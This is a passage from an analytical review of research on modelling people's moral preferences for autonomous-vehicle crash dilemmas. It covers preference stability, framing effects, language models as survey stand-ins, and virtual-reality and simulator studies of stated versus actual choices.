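A mixed logit model instead lets each weight vary across the population, usually along a bell curve. The analyst estimates the average and spread of each weight rather than a single number. The predicted share of people choosing an action is the ordinary logit probability averaged over this distribution. The distribution describes how much people's weights vary but not which person has which weights, so two strangers still get the same prediction. To predict one person's choice, the analyst has to combine the distribution with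 that person's own answers.

A respondent's answers can quickly indicate which group they belong to. As a hypothetical example, suppose 80% of the public would each swerve to save more lives in 90% of dilemmas, and the other 20% would each stay in lane in 90% of them. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a respondent belongs to the lane-keeping group after each answer.

| What she has answered so far | Probability that she is a lane-keeper | Probability that she next answers "stay" |
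|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 26% |
| "Stay" once | 69% | 65% |
| "Stay" twice | 95% | 86% |

Two answers from the person are enough to reverse the prediction, but only because the analyst already knew from other people's answers that there were two camps and how each behaved.

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) applied the same idea to the Moral Machine with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the group's weights and each member's weights together. They reduced the site's characters and circumstances to 18 features, such as being old, female or a doctor. Each person has a weight for every feature, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution around the group's average. If someone's answers give little evidence about a feature, their estimated weight stays close to that average, and it moves away as evidence accumulates.

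The model also estimates which weights are correlated across people. Kim and colleagues expect people who place a high value on infants to place a high value on pregnancy too. If the data confirm this, a person's answer about a baby also changes the model's estimate of how she would treat a pregnant woman, even if she has never seen a dilemma that includes a pregnant woman.

To test the model, the researchers sampled groups of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people from 10,000 visitors who had completed at least one session. They fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. For comparison, they fitted two models that gave everyone the same weights, one with weights for the individual characters and one with weights for the 18 features. A third model gave each person separate weights without using the rest of the group's answers.

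Adding more people did not improve the model with unconnected individuals, because one person's answers did not affect another's weights. The hierarchical model's accuracy kept improving as the group grew. Kim and colleagues attribute its lead over the shared-feature model to the individual weights, and its lead over the unconnected model to what it learns from the group. They show these leads only on a graph, without stating the accuracies. Some of each lead may instead come from the correlations between weights, which their model includes and all three comparison models leave out. Testing a hierarchical model without correlations would have separated the two effects.

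Another limitation of the test is that all 13 answers came from the same person's first 13 dilemmas, often minutes apart. Good predictions under those conditions show that people are consistent in some way during a session, but a personal model installed in a car would need to predict its owner's decisions months or years later.

### Do people agree with themselves?

Neither the Moral Machine data nor the published results of the Dutch survey show how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. The most detailed evidence on this comes from surveys about kidney transplants.

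Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the first study, the patients differed in the decades of life they would gain, child dependents, past drinking and serious crimes. In the second, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. Respondents answered 60 questions per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Of the 112 people recruited, 71 (19 in the first study and 52 in the second) gave the 300 or more answers needed for the analysis.

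Boerstler and colleagues repeated six of the questions in every session, swapping the patients' positions and shuffling the order of the features so that people would be less likely to recognise the repeats. Three of the six had an obvious answer, and three were meant to be controversial. A person's stability on a question was the share of times she gave her more frequent answer.

On the obvious questions, stability was at least 99%. On the questions that actually divided respondents, one in the first study and three in the second, average stability ranged from 85.8% to 89.7%, so people departed from their usual answer 10% to 14% of the time. The abstract gives this range as 10–18%, and the discussion gives it as 10–15%. Individuals varied widely. Some were no more consistent than chance on a controversial question, and only 5 of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly stable on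 all six questions.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain much of this inconsistency. In the second study, respondents were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 11 to 14 seconds against 9 to 10 for the rest. Having too much to compare isn't the whole explanation either, because respondents answered one of the obvious questions the same way 99% of the time even though the patients in it differed on all five features.

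The best predictor of stability was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights and used them to score both patients. On the controversial questions, answers were less stable when the two scores were closer (the rank correlation between gap and stability was 0.54). This complicates building a preference model, because close decisions are the most informative about where a person switches from one option to the other, but her answers to them are the least reliable.

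### Comparing whole models instead of single answers

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session, then checked how often the same person's models predicted the same choice across every possible pair of patients. They used logistic regression, a weighted sum like those described earlier, and random forests, which combine many decision trees and can capture more complicated rules. They then compared different people's models in the same way.

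| Average agreement between models | Random forests, study one | Random forests, study two | Logistic regression, study one | Logistic regression, study two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% | 77.7% |
| A perfectly consistent rule | 88.3% | 88.6% | 90.3% | 89.3% |

The last row is a check on the model fitting. The researchers generated answers from a fixed rule that always ranked the features in the same order, then fitted models to those answers session by session. Random forests from different sessions still disagreed about 12% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to determine the rule. More than half of the 20% disagreement between a person's own sessions could therefore come from the fitting. The rest is evidence that people's decisions did vary, although the comparison would be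 more convincing with several kinds of consistent rule, including ones that trade features off against each other.

Boerstler and colleagues find it surprising that models from the same person's different sessions agreed only about six points more than models from different people. The comparison probably understates the difference, because the models for different people used all of each person's sessions, as many as 600 answers, whereas the models for the same person used one session each. Models fitted to more data are steadier, so different people look more alike than they would if the researchers had compared single sessions throughout.

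### A larger study, and one closer to the road

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the kidney experiment on a larger scale, with eight features per patient and up to five sessions. Of the 1,410 participants, they analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, these participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the question. People who stay for several sessions of 60 questions may well be more conscientious than those who drop out, so the general public's answers could be less stable.

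Keswani and colleagues also tested how instability affects prediction by training neural networks on 80% of each person's answers and testing them on the rest. For one type of network, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose repeated answers and session-by-session models were both unstable than for people for whom both were stable. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because some of an erratic person's test answers are erratic too, and no model can predict those.

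The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everybody's answers, pooled. It made more errors than the personal networks for every category of respondent. This result is consistent with the argument for individual-level models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, because GPT-2 differs from the personal networks in more than its training data. Training the same kind of network on the pooled answers would have shown how much of the difference came from ignoring who was answering.

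For the least stable group, the personal models generally got worse as people answered more questions after the models were trained. Some of the more stable people instead came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have tired and started taking shortcuts, in which case their early answers are the better guide, or may have worked out what they cared about, in which case their later answers are. Choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, so a designer trying to make a car decide like its owner couldn't tell from the owner's choices which week's answers to use.

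In both kidney choices and crash dilemmas, respondents compare descriptions of strangers whose lives are at stake, and the same kinds of model turn their answers into weights. But giving a kidney to one patient benefits that patient, whereas a car that swerves injures someone who would otherwise have been safe. Kidney questions also involve no default action, traffic law or passengers. Boerstler and colleagues say that stability might be very different for choices about autonomous vehicles.

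Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, come closer on one of these points. They studied sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save five people by taking an action that kills one, much as a car might swerve. Their 288 respondents, nearly all British, rated the same six dilemmas twice, 6–8 days apart, on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not". On average, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, and the figure for individual dilemmas ranged from 8% to 20%. About another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. More than half of the respondents reversed their judgment on at least one dilemma.

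Changing one's mind can be good if it comes from thinking the matter over, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people back for a third round. The 241 who gave usable answers were more likely to change a judgment again if they had changed it before, which one wouldn't expect if they had settled on a new view. People who said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas accounted for only about a fifth of the changes across the midpoint. Most of the instability therefore looks more like wavering than reconsideration, although people don't always know or remember why they changed an answer.

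### The limit that instability sets

Suppose a person gives her usual answer to a difficult question 86% of the time, about the average for the controversial questions in Boerstler and colleagues' second study. If her departures from that answer are random, the best possible model of her would always predict the usual answer and would be right 86% of the time. More data or a better algorithm couldn't improve on this.

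Someone who had only one earlier answer to go on would do worse. Two of her answers match if both are the usual one or both are the unusual one:

`0.86² + 0.14² = 0.7396 + 0.0196 ≈ 0.76`

So copying her last answer would be right about 76% of the time. A model can be more accurate than that because it draws on many answers and averages out the occasional odd one. The 76% applies to a person with exactly that stability. In a group where some people are almost perfectly consistent and others answer almost at random, the average is a little higher, about 80% with the spread that Boerstler and colleagues report.

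The 14% in the kidney study is the share of answers that differ from a person's usual one, while the 14% in the sacrificial dilemmas is the share that reversed between two occasions. If a person departs from her usual answer 14% of the time, two of her answers will differ 24% of the time. Reversals of 14% would correspond to giving the usual answer about 92% of the time, leaving aside people who moved to or from the midpoint. The sacrificial dilemmas may therefore have produced steadier judgments than the hardest kidney questions.

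These limits allow a rough estimate of how much a personal model could add. If the Dutch respondents were as stable as people facing the controversial kidney questions, perfect individual models would match about 86% of their answers, compared with 70–77% for the best aggregate model, a possible gain of 9 to 16 points. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the Dutch respondents' stability, and easier questions would raise both limits. An actual personal model would capture only part of the gain, because each respondent gave just 24 answers.

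Instability in people's answers does less damage to an aggregate model than to a model of one person. Suppose 60% of people usually favour swerving, 40% usually favour staying, and everyone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time. A survey would then find about 57% in favour of swerving, a smaller majority but still a majority. The result could reverse if one group changed its answers more often than the other, and Boerstler and colleagues warn against trusting narrow majorities for this reason. Their example is a question on which 53% of answers favoured one patient. With only 52 respondents, though, who was surveyed creates more doubt about that majority than the instability of their answers does.

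A person who regards two outcomes as equally bad may pick one today and the other tomorrow without having changed her view, so unstable answers are not always a failure. A good individual-level model would give each choice a probability near 50%, and the designer would still have to decide what the car should do. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the people affected by the choice would not be indifferent to it, which is a reason not to base the decision on whichever answer she happened to give in the survey.

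### Can language models stand in for respondents?

Surveying each person many times is expensive, so an alternative is to ask a language model what people would say. Most of the evidence on whether this works concerns groups, and it doesn't establish whether a model can predict one person's answers.

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 language models on 20 sets of human survey and experimental data, including the Moral Machine. The models had to predict what share of a group chose each answer. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and 0 means no better than assuming every answer is equally popular. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. If 80% of people would have a car swerve, an even split is 30 percentage points off, and a prediction with a score of 40 is roughly 18 points off, such as 62%. That would be enough to identify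 the majority, but far too imprecise for estimating attribute weights.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, since larger models within a family generally scored higher. But giving models more time to reason didn't help. Hu and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, the training that makes a language model follow requests, improved predictions on questions where people largely agree and worsened them where people are divided. A designer most needs survey data on the divided questions. The benchmark tested narrower groups, such as people of a certain age or religion, using general social surveys and not the Moral Machine, so those tests don't show whether a language model can predict how older and younger people differ over crashes.

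Some studies ask language models for their own choices instead of predictions of other people's. Xu, Sengar and colleagues (2025), in *Where is morality on wheels?*, gave five models 13,122 dilemmas in which a car with failed brakes must hit either its passengers or pedestrians. The preferences differed significantly between models, so if a researcher used a model in place of human respondents, her weights would depend on which model she picked. Xu and colleagues had also reworded their instructions over five rounds of trials until the answers became stable. This is sensible for studying how a model decides, but it makes the stability of the answers partly a product of the instructions, so it can't be compared with the stability of a human respondent's answers.

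*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models' crash choices with human ones. It estimates how strongly each model favours one side of nine contrasts, such as young against old, and measures the distance between those nine figures and the Moral Machine's averages. A short distance would show that a model's preferences resemble the human averages, but the comparison treats one respondent as if it were a population. About three in four human answers spared the younger group. A model that consistently sided with the majority would spare the young more often than that, and its consistency would make it appear further from human opinion.

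None of these three studies tests whether a language model can predict a particular person's decisions. Kim and colleagues' design would be a good start. A researcher could give a language model eight of someone's answers, have it predict the other five, and compare its accuracy with that of a hierarchical model given the same eight. Asking the person the five questions again a week later would show how much of the remaining error a better model could have avoided.

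## How far do the answers depend on how the question is put?

People sometimes answer differently when a researcher repeats a question exactly. Their answers change more predictably when the researcher describes the same crash differently, for example by asking them to imagine being in the car. A preference model has no attribute for most of these differences in description, so two surveys about the same crash can produce different weights, and each set may predict held-out answers to its own survey well.

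### Passenger, pedestrian or observer

*Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) reports four online experiments with 1,390 people, recruited at a German university and from a German survey panel. Participants saw sketches of a car that couldn't stop in time. It could hit an obstacle and kill everyone inside, or hit and kill whoever was on the road. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to imagine being a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Two experiments set one passenger against one, two, five or ten pedestrians, and the other two set one pedestrian against the same numbers of passengers.

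In all four experiments, people in the passenger's role were the least willing to sacrifice the passengers, and people in the pedestrian's role were the most willing. With one life on each side, most participants wanted the car to sacrifice its passenger, though in at least one experiment those in the passenger's role did not. As the numbers became more unequal, majorities in every role favoured saving the larger group, even if they themselves would die.

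In virtual reality, people's perspective mattered only when the danger to the people in the car was obvious. Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, had 184 people watch as passengers, pedestrians or observers while a car with two occupants approached two pedestrians. When the car could veer into a parked van instead, an estimated 99% preferred that, with no significant difference between roles. When it could only veer towards a cliff edge, the figure fell to 53%, and passengers were much less willing to accept it than pedestrians or observers were. Answers also didn't differ significantly by role when the choice was between two groups of pedestrians, but with only about 23 people in each condition, the study could have missed moderate differences. In a second study, with 368 people and simpler animations, participants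 in different roles disagreed mostly about what human drivers should do and largely agreed about self-driving cars.

The same person gives different answers in different roles. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) showed 128 people in a Danish laboratory 28 dilemmas three times, once per role. In half the design, people also answered under time pressure. The table gives the share of answers in which people chose to sacrifice the pedestrians.

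| Imagined role | Up to 5 seconds to answer | Up to 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 32% | 43% |
| Observer | 39% | 50% |
| Passenger | 55% | 58% |

Giving each person separate weights wouldn't solve this problem, because the analyst would still have to choose which role's answers to fit. The design may exaggerate the effect, though, because people who judge the same dilemmas from three roles in a row can easily guess that the researchers expect their answers to differ.

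To explain the effect of time pressure, Frank and colleagues suggest that people in a hurry fall back on a rule against harming innocent pedestrians, and count lives only when they have time to think. In their first online study, with one life on each side, 21.5% of hurried participants and 36.5% of unhurried ones sacrificed the pedestrian. But they excluded a quarter of the sample for answering too slowly in the hurried group or too fast in the unhurried one. People who decide quickly may hold different views from people who hesitate, so the exclusions could have produced part of that gap. The laboratory study, where the gap was 3 to 11 points, is better evidence because it enforced the time limits and excluded nobody.

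Observers' answers are closer to pedestrians' in some studies and to passengers' in others, so a designer can't avoid the conflict between roles by surveying only observers. In the cliff scenario, observers sided with the pedestrians. Across Frank and colleagues' six online studies, they were closer to the passengers, perhaps because most participants were frequent car users. In three of Mayer and colleagues' four experiments, observers' answers were statistically indistinguishable from those of whichever side had more lives at stake, at least when the numbers were very unequal.

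### What is right and what people would buy

A survey can also keep the respondent's role the same and ask for a different kind of judgment. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys in the United States for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015). In the first, 76% of 182 participants said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the third, 259 participants imagined riding with another person, such as a family member, and rated how likely they would be to buy each kind of car on a scale up to 100. The median rating was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths.

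The fourth survey asked 267 people to divide 100 points among several algorithms, three times. An algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as a program for a car respondents would buy. People want other cars to minimise deaths but their own car to protect them. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each person is tempted not to.

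Making such cars compulsory would remove the temptation, but participants disliked that too. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such government regulation and 21 with it. This comparison doesn't isolate the fear of being sacrificed, since some people may simply object to the government deciding. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the gap reflects opinion at the start of a public debate and may not last.

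These answers don't contradict each other, since a person can think that a car should sacrifice her and still not want to buy it. But a model fitted to the purchase answers would put much more weight on passengers' lives than one fitted to the moral answers, and a designer can install only one.

Another possible reason for the gap is that people give noble answers to moral questions because they want to look good. Mayer and colleagues tested this in a fifth experiment with 1,380 people, all in the role of a lone pedestrian. One group said directly whether the car should kill its five passengers "to save me as a pedestrian". The others answered in a way that hid their individual opinions. They saw that statement alongside one about their month of birth, such as "I was born in November or December", and reported only whether they agreed with exactly one of the two, or with both or neither.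 Nobody could work out a person's view from this, but the researchers could recover the group's. If π is the share who agree with the sensitive statement and p is the known share of people born in those months, then:

`share answering "both or neither" = π·p + (1 - π)·(1 - p)`

With p at 15.8%, the answers put π at 40.1%, compared with 41.0% among people asked directly. If people had been hiding selfish views, the estimate for π should have been higher than the direct figure. The standard errors are about 2.4 and 2.3 points, so the experiment rules out a large bias but could have missed one of about five points. It tested only this one statement, and although it showed that people privately stand by their answer, it did not show that they would act on it.

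### Certain death and a chance of injury

The surveys above told participants who would die, except for the two studies by Kallioinen and colleagues, which showed people in danger but not whether they would die. In a real crash, the car would usually have only probabilities. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) asked people to program their own car to hit either a wall, endangering themselves, or five pedestrians. Each option carried a stated chance of serious injury, including death.

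In the first experiment, 94 people chose between hitting pedestrians and hitting a wall. Their own risk of injury if they hit the wall was the same as the pedestrians' risk if they were hit, and it ranged from 10% to 90%. Most choices favoured the wall, but fewer did as the risk rose. This decline is hard to explain with a model that scores each option only by its expected number of injuries. At 10% risk, hitting the pedestrians means 0.5 expected injuries and hitting the wall means 0.1, a difference of 0.4. At 90%, the difference is 3.6. If people preferred the wall because it causes fewer expected injuries, support for it should have grown as the risk rose.

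A second experiment, with 276 people, varied the two risks separately. People chose the wall more often when it was safer for them and when the pedestrians were in greater danger. A third experiment asked 111 people how high the pedestrians' risk would have to be before they would switch to the wall. Because there were five pedestrians, someone minimising expected injuries would switch when the pedestrians' risk reached a fifth of their own. The average threshold rose with the driver's risk but always stayed below it. The average is hard to interpret further because de Melo and colleagues counted "always hit the wall" as 0 and "always hit the pedestrians" as 100. An average of 40 could come from 60 people who would always hit the wall and 40 who would always hit the pedestrians.

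In the fourth experiment, the researchers told half of 200 participants that most people in earlier studies had chosen the wall, and the other half that most had not. Those who heard that most people had chosen the wall were more likely to choose it. This would complicate any plan to update a car's weights through repeated public consultation, because respondents in later rounds would know the earlier results.

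Uncertainty may also make people favour a default action. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) asked 1,638 people in two studies about cars whose actions had known or unknown chances of harming someone, and found a preference for the default, which was braking in lane. Frank and colleagues found no such preference when outcomes were certain. Reversing which person the car would kill if it stayed on course made no significant difference, and most participants spared the pedestrian either way.

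That result also suggests another reading of the Swedish rockfall survey, whose model includes a constant in favour of continuing forward. The constant looks like reluctance to swerve, but some of it may be a preference for sparing pedestrians, because continuing forward always killed the passengers in that survey. If so, applying the constant in a crash where staying in lane would hit a pedestrian would turn a preference for sparing pedestrians into a reason to hit one.

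### When neither victim is the preferred answer

The Moral Machine made visitors choose which group to spare. Someone who thought a car should ignore age could not say so, and her answer counted as a preference for the young or the old. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) reviews the experiments that followed from this criticism. Bigman and Gray (2020) let people choose to treat potential victims equally, and found that participants preferred cars that ignored characteristics such as age and gender. De Freitas and Cikara (2021) found that people were less outraged by a car that killed members of a social group at random than by one that did so deliberately. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) also found support for random choice.

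An invented example shows how much a forced choice can hide. Suppose 60% of respondents want the car to ignore age, 35% want it to spare the young and 5% want it to spare the old. If the first option is removed and two-thirds of the people who wanted it choose to spare the young instead, the survey result would be 75% for sparing the young. That is about the same as in the Moral Machine, even though most respondents in the example don't want the car to consider age.

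A logit model fitted to the forced answers couldn't reveal this. It has no score for the missing option, and if the analyst added one, the model's predicted shares for the other two would fall by the same proportion. The predicted ratio of young to old would stay at 3 to 1, whereas the true ratio in the example is 7 to 1.

One defense of the forced question is that a car with failed brakes has to go somewhere, and "treat them equally" doesn't specify where. Paulo and colleagues accept that point. They argue that people want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics don't influence the decision, and that a designer must add a rule that selects an action. They tested three such rules: choosing at random, alternating between staying on course and swerving, and doing nothing. Each participant judged nine scenarios, which paired each of three sets of victims (a child and an elderly person,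 a doctor and a homeless person, a man and a woman) with each of the three rules as a third option. Participants mainly preferred impartiality, and they found inaction the most attractive way to carry it out.

This makes the earlier support for lotteries harder to interpret. People may have chosen random selection because it was the only impartial answer offered, and might have preferred another if they had seen it. The rules also lead to very different behaviour. With one person on one side and three on the other, a 50:50 lottery kills two people on average, while saving the larger group kills one. If a child and her mother are both in the car's path and it can swerve to miss either of them, doing nothing kills both. Paulo and colleagues suggest combining rules, for instance by drawing lots only among the actions that save the most people. A designer who wanted to follow public opinion would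 have to ask about these combinations, since a preference for impartiality between a man and a woman doesn't show which combination people would choose.

### Drawings, animations and details nobody meant to test

The format of a scenario can change what people think is relevant. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) showed 103 people drawings of traffic scenes and 101 people 3D animations of the same scenes, both with written descriptions. Participants rated how relevant each attribute was to the car's decision, from 1 to 5. The clearest difference came in a low-danger scenario about damage to the car. People who saw the drawing rated the car's preservation at 3.81 and physical harm at 2.66. Those who saw the animation put physical harm first, at 3.38, and rated the car's preservation at 3.11.

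Gros and colleagues conclude that animation made people more utilitarian, but their data have other explanations. Participants who saw animations also gave more weight to the victims' social status, which has no obvious connection with minimising harm. They were less likely to recognise the low-danger scenes as low-danger (50% did, against 60% with drawings), so the animations may have changed what people expected to happen rather than their values. The researchers tested the two groups about a year apart instead of assigning people to formats at random, so the groups may have differed. Relevance ratings also can't be converted into attribute weights. Everyone received text too, so the study doesn't show how either format compares with text alone, the format used in the Dutch survey behind the ethical goal function.

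Frank and colleagues came across two cases where small details in the pictures affected people's answers. In one study with 302 people, they moved the lone passenger from the front seat to the back. The car drove itself in both versions, and the picture showed no steering wheel. Among participants in the passenger's role, the share who chose to sacrifice the pedestrian rose from 18% to 45%. Frank and colleagues think participants held the person in the "driver's" seat partly responsible for the car.

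In another study, researchers expected people to be harsher on a pedestrian who crossed at a red light, but people were more lenient. The researchers then noticed that the light in the picture could be read as applying to the car. When they redrew the picture for the laboratory study, the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian were 3.6 times higher if she crossed on red. The samples and designs also differed, so the drawing may not explain the whole reversal. But a model fitted to responses to the original picture would have given legality a weight with the wrong sign, and testing it on held-out responses to the same picture wouldn't have detected the error.

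### What this does to the weights

In the laboratory study, Frank and colleagues estimated the effects of the survey's format and of the crash itself in one logit model, so the two can be compared. They report each effect as an odds ratio, the factor by which a change multiplies the odds of an answer. The natural logarithm of an odds ratio is the corresponding weight in the model.

| Change | Odds ratio for sacrificing the pedestrians | Weight |
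|---|---|---|
| Four passengers instead of one | 4.59 | +1.52 |
| Pedestrian crosses on red | 3.63 | +1.29 |
| Respondent imagines being a passenger instead of a pedestrian | 2.87 | +1.05 |
| Two passengers instead of one | 2.24 | +0.81 |
| 5 seconds to answer instead of 60 | 0.71 | -0.34 |
| Four pedestrians instead of one | 0.21 | -1.56 |

Changing the respondent's imagined role had a larger effect than putting a second person in the car. A survey that uses only one role can't estimate the effect of role separately, so that effect becomes part of the model's other weights or its constant. A car that used the resulting model would apply that role's point of view in every crash.

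The same figures show that a change of format alters the car's decision only when the two options' scores are already close. Suppose that, from the pedestrian's role, the score for sacrificing the pedestrian is 0.5 below the score for the alternative. Moving to the passenger's role adds 1.05, which puts that option 0.55 ahead, so the car would sacrifice the pedestrian. If the option had started 2.0 behind, it would still be 0.95 behind and the decision would stand. This assumes, as the fitted model does, that the role has the same effect in every dilemma.

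Someone who favours survey-derived rules can reply that the most important preferences have large enough leads to survive changes in how the question is put. The best candidate is the preference for saving more lives, with good evidence that numbers matter in nearly every format. Raising the number of people on one side made participants more willing to save that side in every role that Mayer and colleagues tested, in both countries that Frank and colleagues studied, and for both human drivers and self-driving cars in Kallioinen and colleagues' animations. In the virtual-reality study, an estimated 84% even preferred that the car swerve onto a pavement and endanger a group there to spare one twice as large on the road.

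However, studies differ greatly in how many more lives must be at stake before people favour saving the larger group. When one passenger would die to save one pedestrian, only 23% of Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents approved of sacrificing the passenger, whereas between 58% and 83% of participants in Frank and colleagues' first study did, depending on their role and time limit. Both samples were American. With two passengers against one pedestrian, Mayer and colleagues' observers mostly favoured saving the passengers, but in Frank and colleagues' online version, 42% of unhurried observers and 26% of hurried ones did.

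People also sometimes put other considerations ahead of the number of lives saved. In Kallioinen and colleagues' virtual-reality study, an estimated 71% preferred to endanger a larger group of adults to spare a smaller group that included children. A preference model can represent that trade-off by giving children more weight, so the result is less of a problem for the model than for a simple rule of saving the most lives. The purchase surveys and the lottery are more damaging because they give people a reason to reject a car that saves the most lives, even when one group is much larger than the other.

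The evidence therefore supports a rule that saves ten people over one much more strongly than a rule that saves two over one. For the closer cases, a designer has to choose which question format's answers to use and defend that choice. Gros and colleagues ask people to judge as outside observers, on the grounds that this removes self-interest. Mayer and colleagues suggest asking people to consider that they could be in any of the roles. They cite an experiment in which people who first chose without knowing which victim they would be were then more inclined to save the greater number. Both proposals rest on a view about what makes a moral judgment fair. The designer would need to hold that view before looking at the survey results, because each format will produce its own well-fitting model.

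## Do people at the wheel do what they say in surveys?

A designer choosing between question formats might pick the one whose answers come closest to what people do on the road. Answers can match behaviour at group level, where the same share of people choose an action in the survey and at the wheel, or at individual level, where each person does what she said she would do. If 70% of a group say they would swerve and 70% do swerve, the group figures agree, yet as few as 40% of the whole group may have acted as they said. Agreement at group level would be good enough for an aggregate model, but not for a model of one person.

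Researchers can't stage real crashes, so they have studied virtual cars, driving simulators and real harms much smaller than death.

### Virtual reality

Moving a crash dilemma from text to virtual reality seems to make little difference to whom people spare, at least when they have about four seconds to decide. In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) had 85 people, mostly from a German university, choose which of two obstacles a car should spare. The obstacles included animals and people of different ages. Everyone made 20 choices from written descriptions and 20 from a realistic scene viewed from the driver's seat. Half wore a headset and had about four seconds for each choice, while the rest used an ordinary screen with no time limit. In every format, people spared children about 90% of the time and elderly people about 10%.

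The experiment doesn't rule out moderate differences between the two formats. In the fitted model, the weight for being a child was 9.5, and wearing a headset changed it by somewhere between -2.3 and +4.4. Neither end of that range would reverse the preference, but either could change a close decision. The paper compares overall patterns, so it doesn't show how often one person made the same choice in both formats.

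In a second study, with 93 people, Sütfeld and colleagues cut participants' time to 1.2 seconds for scenes and 1.6 seconds for text. The weights for age shrank by roughly a third. The researchers couldn't tell whether hurried participants had misjudged someone's age or pressed the wrong button, or had lacked time to weigh the options.

Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, also gave people four seconds. Their 189 participants wore headsets and used arrow keys to steer a car between two lanes. With one person in one lane and two, four or six in the other, between 94% and 96% spared the larger group. At group level, this fits the survey evidence that most people want to save more lives, but the paper doesn't compare participants' driving with their own survey answers.

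In another part of the experiment, participants could spare a group only by driving off a cliff. About half were consistently willing to do so, even for the smallest groups. This is weak evidence that people would sacrifice themselves, since nobody was in danger. Some participants said afterwards that the car was too slow to kill anyone, which made driving into the group look like the less harmful option. Of the 216 people recruited, 15 dropped out because of nausea or because they objected to the experiment. The results therefore leave out the moral views of anyone who left because they refused to run over virtual people.

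Other virtual-reality experiments have found large gaps between what people say and what they do. *Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) used the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a large man into its path. Of 20 people who read a description, 20% called pushing him acceptable and 10% said they would do it. Of another 20 who stood on a virtual footbridge with a joystick, 70% pushed him. In a repeat with 60 members of the public, the figures were 10% and 63%.

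Besides being more realistic, the virtual version added a voice telling participants that they could push the man and that they should do it now if they were going to, and the people on the track shouted for help. To test whether holding a joystick encourages pushing, the researchers had another 40 people answer written dilemmas with either a joystick or a keyboard, and found no significant difference. But because one group read the description and another stood on the virtual bridge, the study can't show whether anyone acted against their own stated view.

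*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews an experiment by Patil and colleagues that tested the same 40 people on written and virtual-reality versions of moral dilemmas. On average, participants chose to sacrifice one person to save more in 76% of the written dilemmas and 95% of the virtual ones, so at least 19% of the answers changed between formats.

The kind of dilemma may explain why these gaps are so much larger than those in Sütfeld and colleagues' study. A driver choosing between two occupied lanes will hit someone either way, so she mainly decides whom to spare. Someone on the footbridge also has to decide whether to intervene at all. Virtual reality may make people more willing to intervene without much changing how they value the victims. In a logit model, this would change the constant and leave the attribute weights roughly the same. Sütfeld and colleagues'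 estimates are consistent with this, since people in both studies were less reluctant to change lanes with realistic scenes than with text, although either difference could be due to chance.

### A crash without warning

All of these participants knew a moral choice was coming. Pradhan, Jeong and Ross (2019), in *Is Driving Simulation a Viable Method for Examining Drivers’ Ethical Choices?*, gave 16 drivers no such warning. Each drove a full-size car in front of projection screens for more than ten uneventful minutes. Then a school bus approached in the opposite lane, a truck pulled out from behind it into the driver's path, and the brakes failed. The driver could hit the truck head-on, swerve right into barriers or barrels, or swerve left into the bus. Afterwards, the drivers watched a recording of the scenario and said which response they thought was most ethical.

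Eleven of the 16 drivers later named a response that would have spared the bus as the most ethical, but only seven had spared it. This difference is not statistically significant (p = .29). Eight drivers had done the opposite of what they later called most ethical. The reported test statistic implies that six of them hit the bus and later named a response that would have spared it, while two did the reverse.

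Half is about what one would expect if the drivers' ethical views had nothing to do with their steering:

`(0.6875 × 0.4375) + (0.3125 × 0.5625) ≈ 0.48`

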